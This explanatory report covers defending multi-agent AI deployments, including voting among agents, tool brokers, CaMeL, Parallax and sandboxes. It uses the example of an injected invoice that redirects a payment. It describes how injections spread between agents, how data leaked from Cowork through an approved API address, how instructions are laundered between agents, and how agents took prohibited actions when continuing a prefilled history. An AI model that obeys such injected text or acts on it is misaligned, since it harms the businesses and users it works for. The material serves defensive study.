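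Buying models from several developers helps more, but having different developers is only weak evidence that the models will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that developers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) sensibly treats validators as correlated if they share a model family, a prompt template or a source of documents, unless measurements show otherwise. An operator can run the same set of known injections against each candidate model and see which ones fool several models. As with Littlewood and Strigini's detectors, the best pair may not be the two models with the highest individual scores.

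Giving the voters different inputs looks more promising against prompt injection. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input cannot defeat a voter it never reaches. One agent could read the print shop's invoice while a second prepares the expected payment from the company's own purchase order and supplier register, without seeing the invoice or the first agent's notes. Text hidden in the PDF could then fool only the first agent. This argument rests mainly on the models above, since none of these experiments measured how much separate inputs reduce successful attacks. The separation fails if the first agent can edit the purchase order, because the attacker can then reach the second agent through it. An agent that sees less will also sometimes object to a legitimate payment, for instance when the shop has added an agreed delivery charge.

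Using different tools and machines protects against flaws in ordinary software. *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues, 2006) lists many parts that an operator can vary, including databases, compilers, software libraries, locations and administrators. Separate administrators help against an attacker who tricks a member of staff. Ready-made products are cheap to vary because competing versions already exist, whereas a second custom-written version costs about 70 to 80% as much as the first.

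That estimate predates language models that write code. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using them to produce many versions of a program, now that each version costs so little. In one experiment that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites, a majority vote of three agent-written versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. That gain is useful for a small program such as a tool broker, but it is much smaller than independent failures would give. The versions also share any mistake in the specification. If it omits the rule that changed bank details must be confirmed by phone, all three brokers will approve a payment to the fraudster.

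The best second check on the accounts agent may be something other than a language model. The tool broker's check against the supplier register has little in common with the model, because instructions written in the invoice don't affect it. It can still fail if the register is outdated or a fraudulent bill shows the right account number, and deterministic checks only cover what someone has written a rule for. But to redirect the £4,800, an attacker would have to mislead the model and also get a false account number into the register. Two more models reading the same PDF would cost more to run and might be misled by the same sentence.

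## Can a group of agents stay correct when one is hostile?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. They cite no experiment alongside this advice, and they also warn that one compromised agent can exploit a group's trust and consensus mechanisms. Experiments with language models support the advice for some kinds of group and count against it for others.

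### Why honest agents disagree

Voting among replicas works because honest copies give identical answers, but two honest copies of the accounts agent may answer differently. The agencies give three reasons: model output is partly random, each agent may be working from different text, and the outside world changes between readings. An operator can turn down the randomness, but a second agent that opens the mailbox a minute later may still find a new email.

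Two different plans may also both be right. Suppose the print shop sends its £4,800 bill with a credit note for £300. One agent proposes paying £4,500, while another proposes paying the full amount and saving the credit for next month. Their votes are tied, so a hostile third agent could pick the winner, or prevent a majority by proposing something else.

Even honest agents tend to diverge over a long task. If two of them choose the same next step 90% of the time, they will match on all ten steps of a ten-step task only about 35% of the time. Once they differ, they are working from different situations, so comparing their later steps is of little use.

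### Final answers, tool calls or approvals

How much this matters depends on what the agents vote on. Voting on final answers suits questions with one short answer, such as the total on an invoice, because agents can reach the same total through different steps. Most of the experiments below use such questions. But the vote comes too late if an agent has already sent money or deleted files.

Agents can instead vote on each tool call before the harness executes it. The harness compares the structured fields of the proposed calls, executes the winning call once and gives every agent the same result. This keeps the agents in sync, much as PBFT does for replicas, so early differences do not accumulate. But the company pays for several model runs at every step, and if the shared result contains an injection, all the agents read it.

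In an approval vote, one agent proposes an action and the others answer yes or no. Two acceptable plans no longer cause a deadlock, because the approvers judge only one plan at a time. Approval voting suits agents best, but it lets a hostile proposer choose what to put to the vote and try again after a refusal. Suppose three approvers each wrongly accept a bad payment 5% of the time, independently. A majority accepts it about 0.7% of the time. If the proposer can submit 100 variations, the chance that at least one passes is about 52%. The harness should count refusals and suspend a proposer that collects too many.

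### Can agents agree by talking?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents could agree on something that did not matter to any of them. They gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. In each round, the agents announced a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The test ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

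With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B, both small models. Groups of four agreed more often (46.6%) than groups of sixteen (33.3%).

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones (11% to 33% of the group) and ran each combination 25 times. These attackers were weaker than Byzantine replicas because they could not send different messages to different peers. Even so, a single one was enough to make agreement collapse. The groups seldom settled on a bad number. They mostly failed by running out of time, which is usually safer for payments.

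A simple software filter can fix much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) set a similar task for 15 honest agents running a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and added hostile agents that pushed towards the extremes. With *f* hostile agents, the filter removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the rest. At one randomness setting, unfiltered groups agreed in 10% of runs with two hostile agents and in 30% with four, while filtered groups agreed in every run. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the filter helped at every setting.

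The filter helped even when no agent was hostile. Agreement rose from 60% to 100% when it removed the six highest and six lowest numbers. The models had trouble converging, and the filter narrowed their choices.

This method works only for values that can be meaningfully averaged. It could help agents estimate next month's printing costs, but not choose between two bank account numbers. A hostile agent could also get past the filter by giving values within the honest agents' range. The experiments measured only whether agents agreed, since no number was more correct than another.

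### One faulty agent on a working team

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six existing multi-agent systems on tasks whose answers can be better or worse: writing code, solving maths problems, translating sentences and judging texts. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would slip in subtle errors or by altering its messages on the way to the other agents. The systems had two to five agents, so the faulty share ranged from 20% to 50%.

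| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Some exchange messages below a judge or critic | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues think the loss is smaller in the hierarchical systems because a judge or critic sees several agents' answers to the same problem. In a chain, the next agent receives only one version and has nothing to compare it with.

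The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because each structure is represented by only two systems, which differ in other ways, and the models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old. More importantly, the main tests never corrupted the judge. In a separate test on two of the other systems, corrupting the agents that hand out work did more damage than corrupting the agents that carry it out. One software team scored 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

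*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) coordinates agents without a leader. Several evaluators score each proposed answer, and software combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of middle value that a few false scores cannot move far. This method needs most evaluators to be honest, but it doesn't depend on a single judge being honest every time.

Huang and colleagues also tried two repairs. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. A three-agent chain that wrote code scored 76.2 without faults, 43.3 with a faulty programmer, and 75.0 once both repairs were added. However, the inspector is now a trusted component, and an attacker who compromised it could rewrite everything the agents sent one another.

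Messages could also cause agents to abandon a correct judgement. In one case, an agent noticed an error in some code but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Such comments could mislead all six systems.

### Should confident agents count for more?

Some designs try to identify the honest agents by their confidence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called CP-WBFT. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. A second version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity instead of using the confidence that agents report.

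Each test group had seven agents, six of which (86%) counted as hostile. The second version answered all ten maths and all ten safety questions correctly, whichever agents could communicate with each other. The version with reported confidence got 90% to 100% of the maths questions right, but 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

These "hostile" agents were weaker models that made honest mistakes. In the version with reported confidence, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the other six ran GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong. Still, 59% to 70% of the group's first answers to the maths questions were correct, so at least half of the supposedly hostile agents' answers were right. The experiment shows that a group can learn to follow its best member, but it provides little evidence about how a group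 handles an agent that lies.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a hostile agent to a group of four strong agents and two weaker ones. The hostile agent gave weak answers and always claimed full confidence. One of the seven agents (14%) was therefore hostile, and three (43%) were unreliable in some way. On 30 commonsense questions, CP-WBFT reduced the agents' average accuracy from about 69% to between 14% and 37%, depending on which agents could communicate.

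The paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores the confidence that agents report. Each agent scores the answers it receives and its own. It discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then reconsiders its answer using the rest. The group repeats this for six rounds. On the same questions, average accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

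The method depends on how well the honest agents judge answers. An agent that is confidently wrong may discard the answers that could have corrected it. The method also requires 91 model calls for seven agents to answer one question, compared with seven for a vote without discussion.

In the hardest test for the defence, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three hostile ones on problems from a mathematics competition. All four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem. After discussion, the honest majority was right on 10% of problems under CP-WBFT and 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. A plain majority vote before the discussion would have scored 100%, because four of the seven answers were always correct.

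Discussion helps agents that start out wrong. On 500 maths problems, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the accuracy of weak honest agents from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and of strong ones from 68% to about 71%. A sensible compromise is to vote first and discuss only when there is no majority. An attacker could still force a discussion by creating a tie, so tied votes on payments should go to a clerk.

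### How can a group survive more than a third?

Several of these groups gave good answers with more than a third of their members hostile, whereas PBFT requires that fewer than a third of its replicas be hostile. That limit still holds, because it applies to a harder problem. Replicas deciding the order of two requests can't tell by inspection which order is right. They also have no trusted party to count the votes, and their protocol has to withstand the worst possible attack.

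A correct answer to a maths problem is often recognisable. Suppose a program asks 100 agents for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If 99 lie and one answers 89 and 97, the program can verify that answer by multiplying the two numbers, and ignore the other agents. Language models check most answers less reliably, but a strong model can often detect a wrong solution, which is how one good agent can lead six weaker ones.

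Ordinary software that collects and counts the answers also lowers the requirement. Like the trusted counters described earlier, it stops hostile agents from telling different peers different things, so an honest majority that gives the same answer is enough. A group of seven agents can then withstand three hostile members, which was the balance in the competition test.

The remaining successes are partly due to weak attacks. Anand and Pappas found that their filter kept working past the one-third limit, and they explain that exceeding the limit means only that some attack could defeat the group. Their hostile agents kept proposing extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove.

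A correct payment is harder to recognize. An agent cannot tell from the invoice alone whether a bank account belongs to the print shop. The tool broker can check the supplier register, and once it has, a vote adds little. Voting is more useful for questions that no rule covers, such as whether the company ordered the work an invoice describes.

### Messages that change the reader

A PBFT replica treats messages from other replicas as data, so a false message cannot turn an honest replica hostile unless the software has a flaw. An agent reads other agents' messages as text alongside its instructions, so a message can persuade it or inject new instructions. The number of hostile members, *f*, can therefore grow while the group is deciding. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, whereas the usual concern is who can alter data.

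*Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that an injection can spread from agent to agent if it includes an instruction to copy it into outgoing messages. Such an injection spreads faster when all agents share one message history than when each sees only some of the messages, according to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025).

*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that spread goals or ideologies by openly persuading others, without hiding the text. The agents also wrote these ideas into files, where the ideas survived after the harness cleared the agents' working context. The ideas failed to spread among agents that had received an explicit warning about them. But warnings may also make it harder for agents to agree. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, telling Qwen3-14B agents that hostile peers might exist cut valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though no peers were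 hostile.

Separate memories and a ban on direct messages do not stop the spread either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated offices and households in which each person had a private assistant and the assistants could affect one another only through files people shared. One assistant read a poisoned file and stored its text in memory. It later put the text into a new file, which another person's assistant read. Averaged over 36 simulated settings, one poisoned file planted the attacker's goal in 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

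Agents may also trust another agent's unfinished work too much. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents on four model services 20 tasks, each with one prohibited action. The agents took that action in 0% to 5% of cases on the ordinary version of the tasks. The researchers then gave the agent a history in which a modified model had already inspected the task and was about to take the prohibited action, and told the agent to continue. It did so in 40% to 95% of cases. Asking directly for the same harmful result worked 5 to 45 percentage points less often.

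The harness presented this history as the agent's own earlier work, which probably influences the agent more than a message from another agent would. Each agent also tried each version only once. The result is still a reason to avoid the common shortcut of having the main agent continue from a sub-agent's entire working history.

### When does the spread die out?

A simple model from epidemiology shows what makes the difference. Let *k* be the number of agents that read a compromised agent's output before someone cleans it up, and *p* the chance that each reader becomes compromised and passes the text on. The reproduction number is

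*R* = *k* × *p*

Let *R* be the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If *R* is above 1, the compromise can spread until few clean agents are left. If *R* is below 1, the spread dies out after reaching 1 / (1 − *R*) agents on average, including the first.

| Readers per agent | Chance of taking over each | *R* | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 2.0 | Probably grows, with an 11% chance of dying out by luck |
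| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | Stops after 5 agents on average |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | Stops after 2 agents on average |
| 2 | 10% | 0.2 | Usually stops with the first agent |

The first row matches the most resistant model in *AgentWorm* (2026). The least resistant model there has an *R* of 4.2. Both numbers are projections based on measured success rates and an assumed five contacts per agent, not measurements from an actual outbreak.

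*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that halving the number of readers helps as much as halving *p*, the chance that each one is fooled, because only the product of the two matters. An operator can usually control the number of readers more reliably than *p*. If 30 agents all read one forum, each has 29 readers, and *p* must stay below about 3.4%. The model assumes that takeovers are independent, but 12 of the 15 trading systems in that paper rely on the same family of models, so text that fools one of their agents will probably fool the next.

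In simulations with 30 assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that each assistant infected early went on to infect an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. But 53% of all infected assistants infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three assistants that spread the infectious text furthest were also the most widely read in their runs. Closely checking the few most widely read files and agents may therefore do more good than checking everything lightly.

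Files also make an outbreak last longer. One poisoned file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end the outbreak, because the assistant can open the file again. An operator estimating *k* has to include everyone who will read the agent's files, including those who read them after the agent itself is clean.

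A hostile agent can win a small vote even when *R* is below 1, which is low enough to protect a large organisation from an epidemic. Suppose one of three approvers is hostile and has an independent 20% chance of taking over each of the other two. *R* is only 0.4, but the hostile approver has a 36% chance of taking over at least one of them and gaining a majority.

### Barriers between agents

The most direct remedy is for each agent to judge the case before it sees the others' answers. The harness collects the answers and ordinary software counts them, so a hostile agent has only one vote and its answer cannot sway the others. It can still influence them if they all read the same poisoned document, which is the shared cause that limits voting among similar models.

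The agents must actually be separate from one another. Wu and colleagues examined software that runs many agents in parallel on tasks meant to be independent. With the default settings of one popular package, mini-SWE-agent, they could pass data between two supposedly separate containers over a shared network. Another package, Harbor, gave each session its own network and blocked the same attempt. The message board in OpenAI's July tests carried more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, according to Redwood Research.

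When agents have to communicate, the harness can restrict what they send. A purchasing agent might report an order number, a quantity and a delivery date in fixed fields, and the harness would reject anything else. This leaves little room for a prompt injection and avoids passing on the agent's working history. The harness could keep the agent's written explanation in a log for people to read. A hostile purchasing agent can still confirm a delivery that never arrived. Fixed fields also leave no place to report unexpected problems, such as half the leaflets being misprinted, so some cases will need a person.

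Labels are a milder option. *Prompt Infection* proposes that the harness mark each message that comes from another agent. Combined with other defences, this reduced infections significantly, but *Prompt Infection* warns that attacks generated by software might get round it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening text before an assistant saves it to memory. An existing classifier, used to check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, caught every infected memory produced by the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the classifier would presumably write less obvious text.

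A message should also not be enough to authorize an action. If the purchasing agent writes that the finance director has approved a payment, the harness should check its own records for the director's approval. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents authenticate their messages to one another, that delegated permissions expire, that the system record who granted them, and that no agent be able to change its own privileges. Authentication helps against impostors by proving who sent a message, but a compromised agent can still authenticate.

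### Which groups are worth having?

For a payment such as the print shop's £4,800, the evidence favours using three approvers that see the proposed payment and their own source documents, but not one another's opinions. The harness counts their votes and sends any payment without a majority to a clerk. One hostile approver then cannot approve or block a payment alone. At least one approver should work from records other than the invoice.

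A judge that compares several separate answers is a reasonable alternative when the answers are too varied to tally, as with program code. The company then has to protect the judge better than the other agents, and should replace it with ordinary software where it can, for instance by running tests on the code. Chains are a poor choice for anything important unless something outside the chain checks the result. Open discussion until everyone agrees is useful when trusted agents face hard problems, but it gives a hostile member the most chances to persuade the rest.

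The agencies' advice on multi-agent approval is therefore sound when the agents judge separately, but much less sound when they share a conversation. The human approver that the agencies add for high-stakes decisions also needs to judge independently. A clerk who reads only the agents' summary of the invoice may repeat their mistake. Phoning the supplier would give the clerk new information.

Operators should review the disputed cases before removing an approver that keeps disagreeing with the others. If two other approvers are compromised, the one that disagrees with them may be the only one still working properly.

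## What can bound the actions of a compromised agent?

Three approvers can vote on a payment, but software still has to send it. If that software acts on any message that looks like an approved request, a hostile agent can skip the vote. Designers of intrusion-tolerant systems had the same problem with hostile replicas, so they divided the system into a large part that might do anything and a small part that engineers could make reliable.

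### A small part for the critical steps

Verissimo and colleagues call the small part a wormhole and the rest the payload. Payload programs do the ordinary work and may be slow, faulty or hostile. For a few crucial steps they call the wormhole, which always returns trustworthy results. A wormhole can serve one machine, or a private channel can link the wormholes on several. This description fits the trusted counters that let a replicated service run on fewer machines and the circuit boards that start scheduled repairs.

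The wormhole design is a compromise between two assumptions about failure. A system that assumes any component may do anything needs many replicas and slow protocols. Assuming that components only crash allows fewer replicas and faster protocols, but an attacker can make that assumption false. A wormhole confines the crash-only assumption to one part of the system, where engineers can work to make it true. Verissimo and colleagues want this part to be small and simple so that engineers can verify its behaviour. They also accept that some operations are too valuable to depend on it and still need Byzantine protocols with no trusted part.

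In an agent deployment, the model belongs in the payload. Three pieces of ordinary software can act as the wormhole:

- A tool broker decides whether each tool call goes ahead.
- A credential store holds passwords and bank tokens, and releases them to the broker but never to the model.
- A network filter blocks every connection that does not go through the broker.

The broker depends on the other two, because an agent that could read the bank token and open its own connection to the bank could bypass the broker.

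*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) compares this arrangement to an ordinary computer. The model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel that controls the machine, and tool calls are requests to the kernel. The paper examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar programs. In all four, the code that controls file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over the input code could also bypass the file checks. The programs also kept some security rules in text files for the model to read, and later text can lead the model to ignore them.

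The interface between model and broker can be simple. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which agents return only structured proposals, and ordinary software checks, records and applies them. Agents built a web page and part of a clinical dashboard this way without producing any invalid proposals. Nobody attacked the system, so the result shows only that agents can do ordinary work through such a restricted interface.

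### One payment through the broker

Suppose the poisoned invoice has done its work, and the accounts agent asks to send £4,800 to the false account. A careful broker would handle the request like this:

1. The broker identifies the sender from a session token that the harness issued, whatever name appears in the request. The token carries fewer rights than the owner's own login and expires with the session.
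2. It looks up what this agent may do. The accounts agent may request payments to registered suppliers, but it may not edit the register.
3. It compares the amount with a limit for one payment, say £5,000, and with running totals for the day and the supplier. Without the totals, a hijacked agent could send £4,800 ten times.
4. It checks where the account number came from. This one came from the agent's notes, which took it from an email, and the rules accept account numbers only from the supplier register.
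5. It holds the payment and asks a clerk, showing the number on file beside the requested one. The clerk's approval covers this exact account and amount, so the agent cannot alter either afterwards.
6. If the clerk approves, the broker takes the bank token from the credential store and sends the payment. A unique reference number prevents a second transfer if the broker has to retry. The model learns only whether the payment went through.

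The request passes the first three checks, and only the origin of the account number gives it away.

The broker can avoid that check by refusing to take account numbers from the model. The agent then names the supplier and the invoice, and the broker fills in the account from the register, so the sentence hidden in the PDF cannot supply a different account number.

Some values, such as the amount on a bill, have to come from outside, so the broker needs a record of their origin. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records whether each value in a tool call came from the user, a trusted tool or outside content. Because the agent itself reports these origins and could lie if hijacked, Agent-Sentry also compares sensitive values with a list of known ones and asks a language model about unclear cases. In tests, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that had succeeded without it, but also 4.9%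 of legitimate runs.

### Parallax: separating reasoning from action

A broker is useless if the agent can bypass it to reach files or the network. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a design that treats the model as fully compromised from the start. The process that runs the conversation with the model has no access to files or the command line, and it can connect only to the model's provider and a separate process called the engine. The engine carries out actions and takes no part in the conversation.

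Each time the program starts, the agent process tries several actions that should fail, such as writing a file or opening an unauthorised connection. If any of them succeeds, the program stops.

A validator inside the engine examines every proposed action, using the most predictable methods first.

| Tier | What decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about actions and their targets, such as never reading stored login keys | Covers only what somebody has written down |
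| 1 | 37 patterns of dangerous content and a small trained classifier, either of which can block | The classifier learned from examples of injected text, not of agents' actions |
| 2 | A separate language model that sees the action and nothing else | 100 calls a day by default |
| 3 | A person | No answer within five minutes counts as a refusal |

An error at any tier blocks the action. The language model at tier 2 does not receive the conversation, so an attacker can influence it only through the action itself. To catch such an attempt, the validator gives the model a secret string to repeat and blocks the action if the string is missing from the reply. This isolation also limits what the model can check. For example, if it receives a £4,800 payment but no invoice, it cannot determine whether the company owes the money.

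Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm spread over several steps. An agent might read a password file, put the password into a web address and then open the address. Parallax labels data by sensitivity when the agent reads it and carries the label into later actions. The validator can then stop restricted data from leaving, though data that the labelling rules miss can still get out.

Agents can create helpers, but a helper has to pass the same checks, cannot create helpers of its own and gets only the tools chosen for its task. A hijacked agent therefore gains nothing by sending a dangerous job to a helper.

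Parallax stopped about 99% of 280 hostile actions in Fokou's own tests, but its trusted part, the engine, is much larger than a wormhole should be. It contains the file and command-line tools, browser automation, a memory system, a web server and the software that connects to outside tools. A flaw in any of these would be inside the trusted boundary, and Fokou acknowledges that a compromised engine defeats the whole design. A company could reduce this risk by keeping only the validator and credentials in the trusted process and running each tool in its own sandbox.

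### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Labels are hard to track after data passes through a language model, because the model can reword what it reads. CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping outside data away from the model that plans.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

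Suppose a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay the print shop's latest invoice. The privileged model receives only this request and the descriptions of its tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, and sends the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The sentence hidden in the PDF reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add a step, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger, because the program is already written.

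The sentence can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns. Under Willison's original proposal, the money would then go to the attacker. CaMeL addresses this with capabilities, which are tags recording where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, and the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policy before each tool call. Here the account number is tagged as coming from the invoice, so a rule that account numbers must come from a trusted source would stop the payment or refer it to the clerk. If the program had looked up the number in the supplier register instead, the payment would have gone through.

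CaMeL checks each step only when it reaches it, so a long job can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. It maps the sequences of steps the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. One sample rule requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program leaves out the approval, CaMeLoT reports the offending sequence, and the privileged model can rewrite the program before any tool runs. The map includes some sequences that could never happen, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

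Another of their sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the accounts agent from paying nearly every bill, because the amount comes from the invoice. The company would do better to accept the amount if it matches the purchase order.

CaMeL's designers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests. Later tests confirm its security but also show drawbacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to their target. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to write a program instead of choosing a tool.

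AgentDojo also makes any defence that plans in advance look better than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, for example because a shop's checkout page asks the customer to log in first. Undefended agents running three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of these tasks. CaMeL completed none, even when nobody was attacking. DRIFT, which also plans in advance but can check and accept later changes, completed 30% to 37% with the same models.

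Those models are now old, and newer ones write better plans. But a planner that isn't allowed to read the checkout page can plan only for what it guesses the page will contain. CaMeL therefore suits jobs whose steps are known in advance, such as paying an invoice, better than jobs such as planning a trip.

### Three kinds of isolation at Anthropic

CaMeL and Parallax control individual tool calls. But a coding agent often needs to run programs of its own, and a broker that receives only the command to start a program has little information about what the program will do. Anthropic limits what these programs can access.

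| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, in a sandbox provided by the operating system | Can read files, write inside the project folder and, by default, not use the network |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Only the folders that the user has shared |

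The choice of boundary depends partly on whether the user can judge a request for more access. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can read a command before allowing it. Cowork is for office workers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Cowork users can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Passwords stay in the computer's key store, outside the virtual machine.

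These designs also differ in who can make exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, and a persuasive injection or a careless click can get a command run without it. The first version of Cowork kept the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside. The code that the agent executes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that this code can use.

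Cowork's approach is better for the accounts agent, because a clerk can judge whether the company owes the print shop money but shouldn't have to judge whether a shell command is safe.

### What an approved channel lets through

Cowork's network filter allowed connections only to a short list of addresses. One was Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could steal files through it. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

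Anthropic used to treat the list as a set of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach through that address. The new filter allows a request only if it carries the virtual machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The filter runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from anybody else's.

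OpenAI made a similar mistake with Artifactory, the package service that became its test agents' route to the internet.

If the accounts agent can connect to the bank's website, it may also be able to add payees, raise payment limits and download years of statements. The broker should therefore approve specific functions, such as "pay a registered supplier", and give the agent no direct connection to the bank. The bank token should carry the same restriction, in case somebody bypasses the broker. Even a narrow function can leak small amounts of data. For example, the agent could put a password in a payment's reference line, so the broker should write that line itself.

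A boundary can also fail because it takes effect too late. Claude Code, for example, ran commands from projects before the user had agreed to trust them. It now waits for the user's answer before reading a project's settings. Anthropic advises developers to be as suspicious of opening a project or loading its configuration as they are of a request from the internet.

In these cases the standard sandboxes and virtual machines held, but the parts Anthropic wrote itself failed. Established isolation software has survived years of attacks, while a company's new filter has usually faced none.

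### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. This makes an attacker's request more likely to be approved when it arrives among a hundred harmless ones.

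Adding the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because commands that stay within its limits no longer need approval. Experienced users let Claude proceed without asking for permission about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. This way of supervising works for someone who is watching and understands the commands, but it would not help a clerk who learns of a payment after it has been sent.

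The broker should therefore ask the clerk for approval rarely, and only when the clerk's review can help. Suppose the company makes 400 payments a month, and 12 of them go to a new or changed account. A clerk who has to approve all 400 will soon start approving them without checking, but would have time to phone each supplier if asked about only the 12. Parallax also limits how many approval requests it sends to a person, since an attacker could otherwise use them to wear that person down.

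### Splitting the authority to pay

If an attacker takes over a broker that holds the whole bank token, the attacker can pay anyone. The company can avoid this by dividing the authority among several components, so that no single one can complete a dangerous action.

The simplest way to bound a compromised agent's actions is to split permissions between agents. For example, one agent can be allowed only to propose changes to the supplier register, and another only to request payments. To redirect the £4,800 through the register, an attacker would have to compromise both agents, or compromise one and use it to deceive the other.

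Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such deception can be easy. One of their agents could read a database of job applicants and another could send messages, but neither could do both. A third agent coordinated them by giving them instructions, and a separate copy of CaMeL protected each of the three agents. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, but text planted in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator never read that text, but its program pasted the summary into the instructions for the messaging agent, which trusted them and emailed the data to the outside address.

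Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in almost any hierarchy of such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and tags stay attached to data when it moves between agents. Outside data can still influence which of several planned steps an agent takes, but it cannot add a new one.

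On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. These averages mostly reflect attacks on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might still have succeeded.

Threshold signatures can enforce a split even if the software that counts approvals is hostile. The company divides its payment key among three signing programs on separate machines, any two of which can produce a valid signature. Each makes its own check before it contributes:

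- The first compares the account with the supplier register.
- The second compares the amount with the purchase order.
- The third waits for a clerk's approval.

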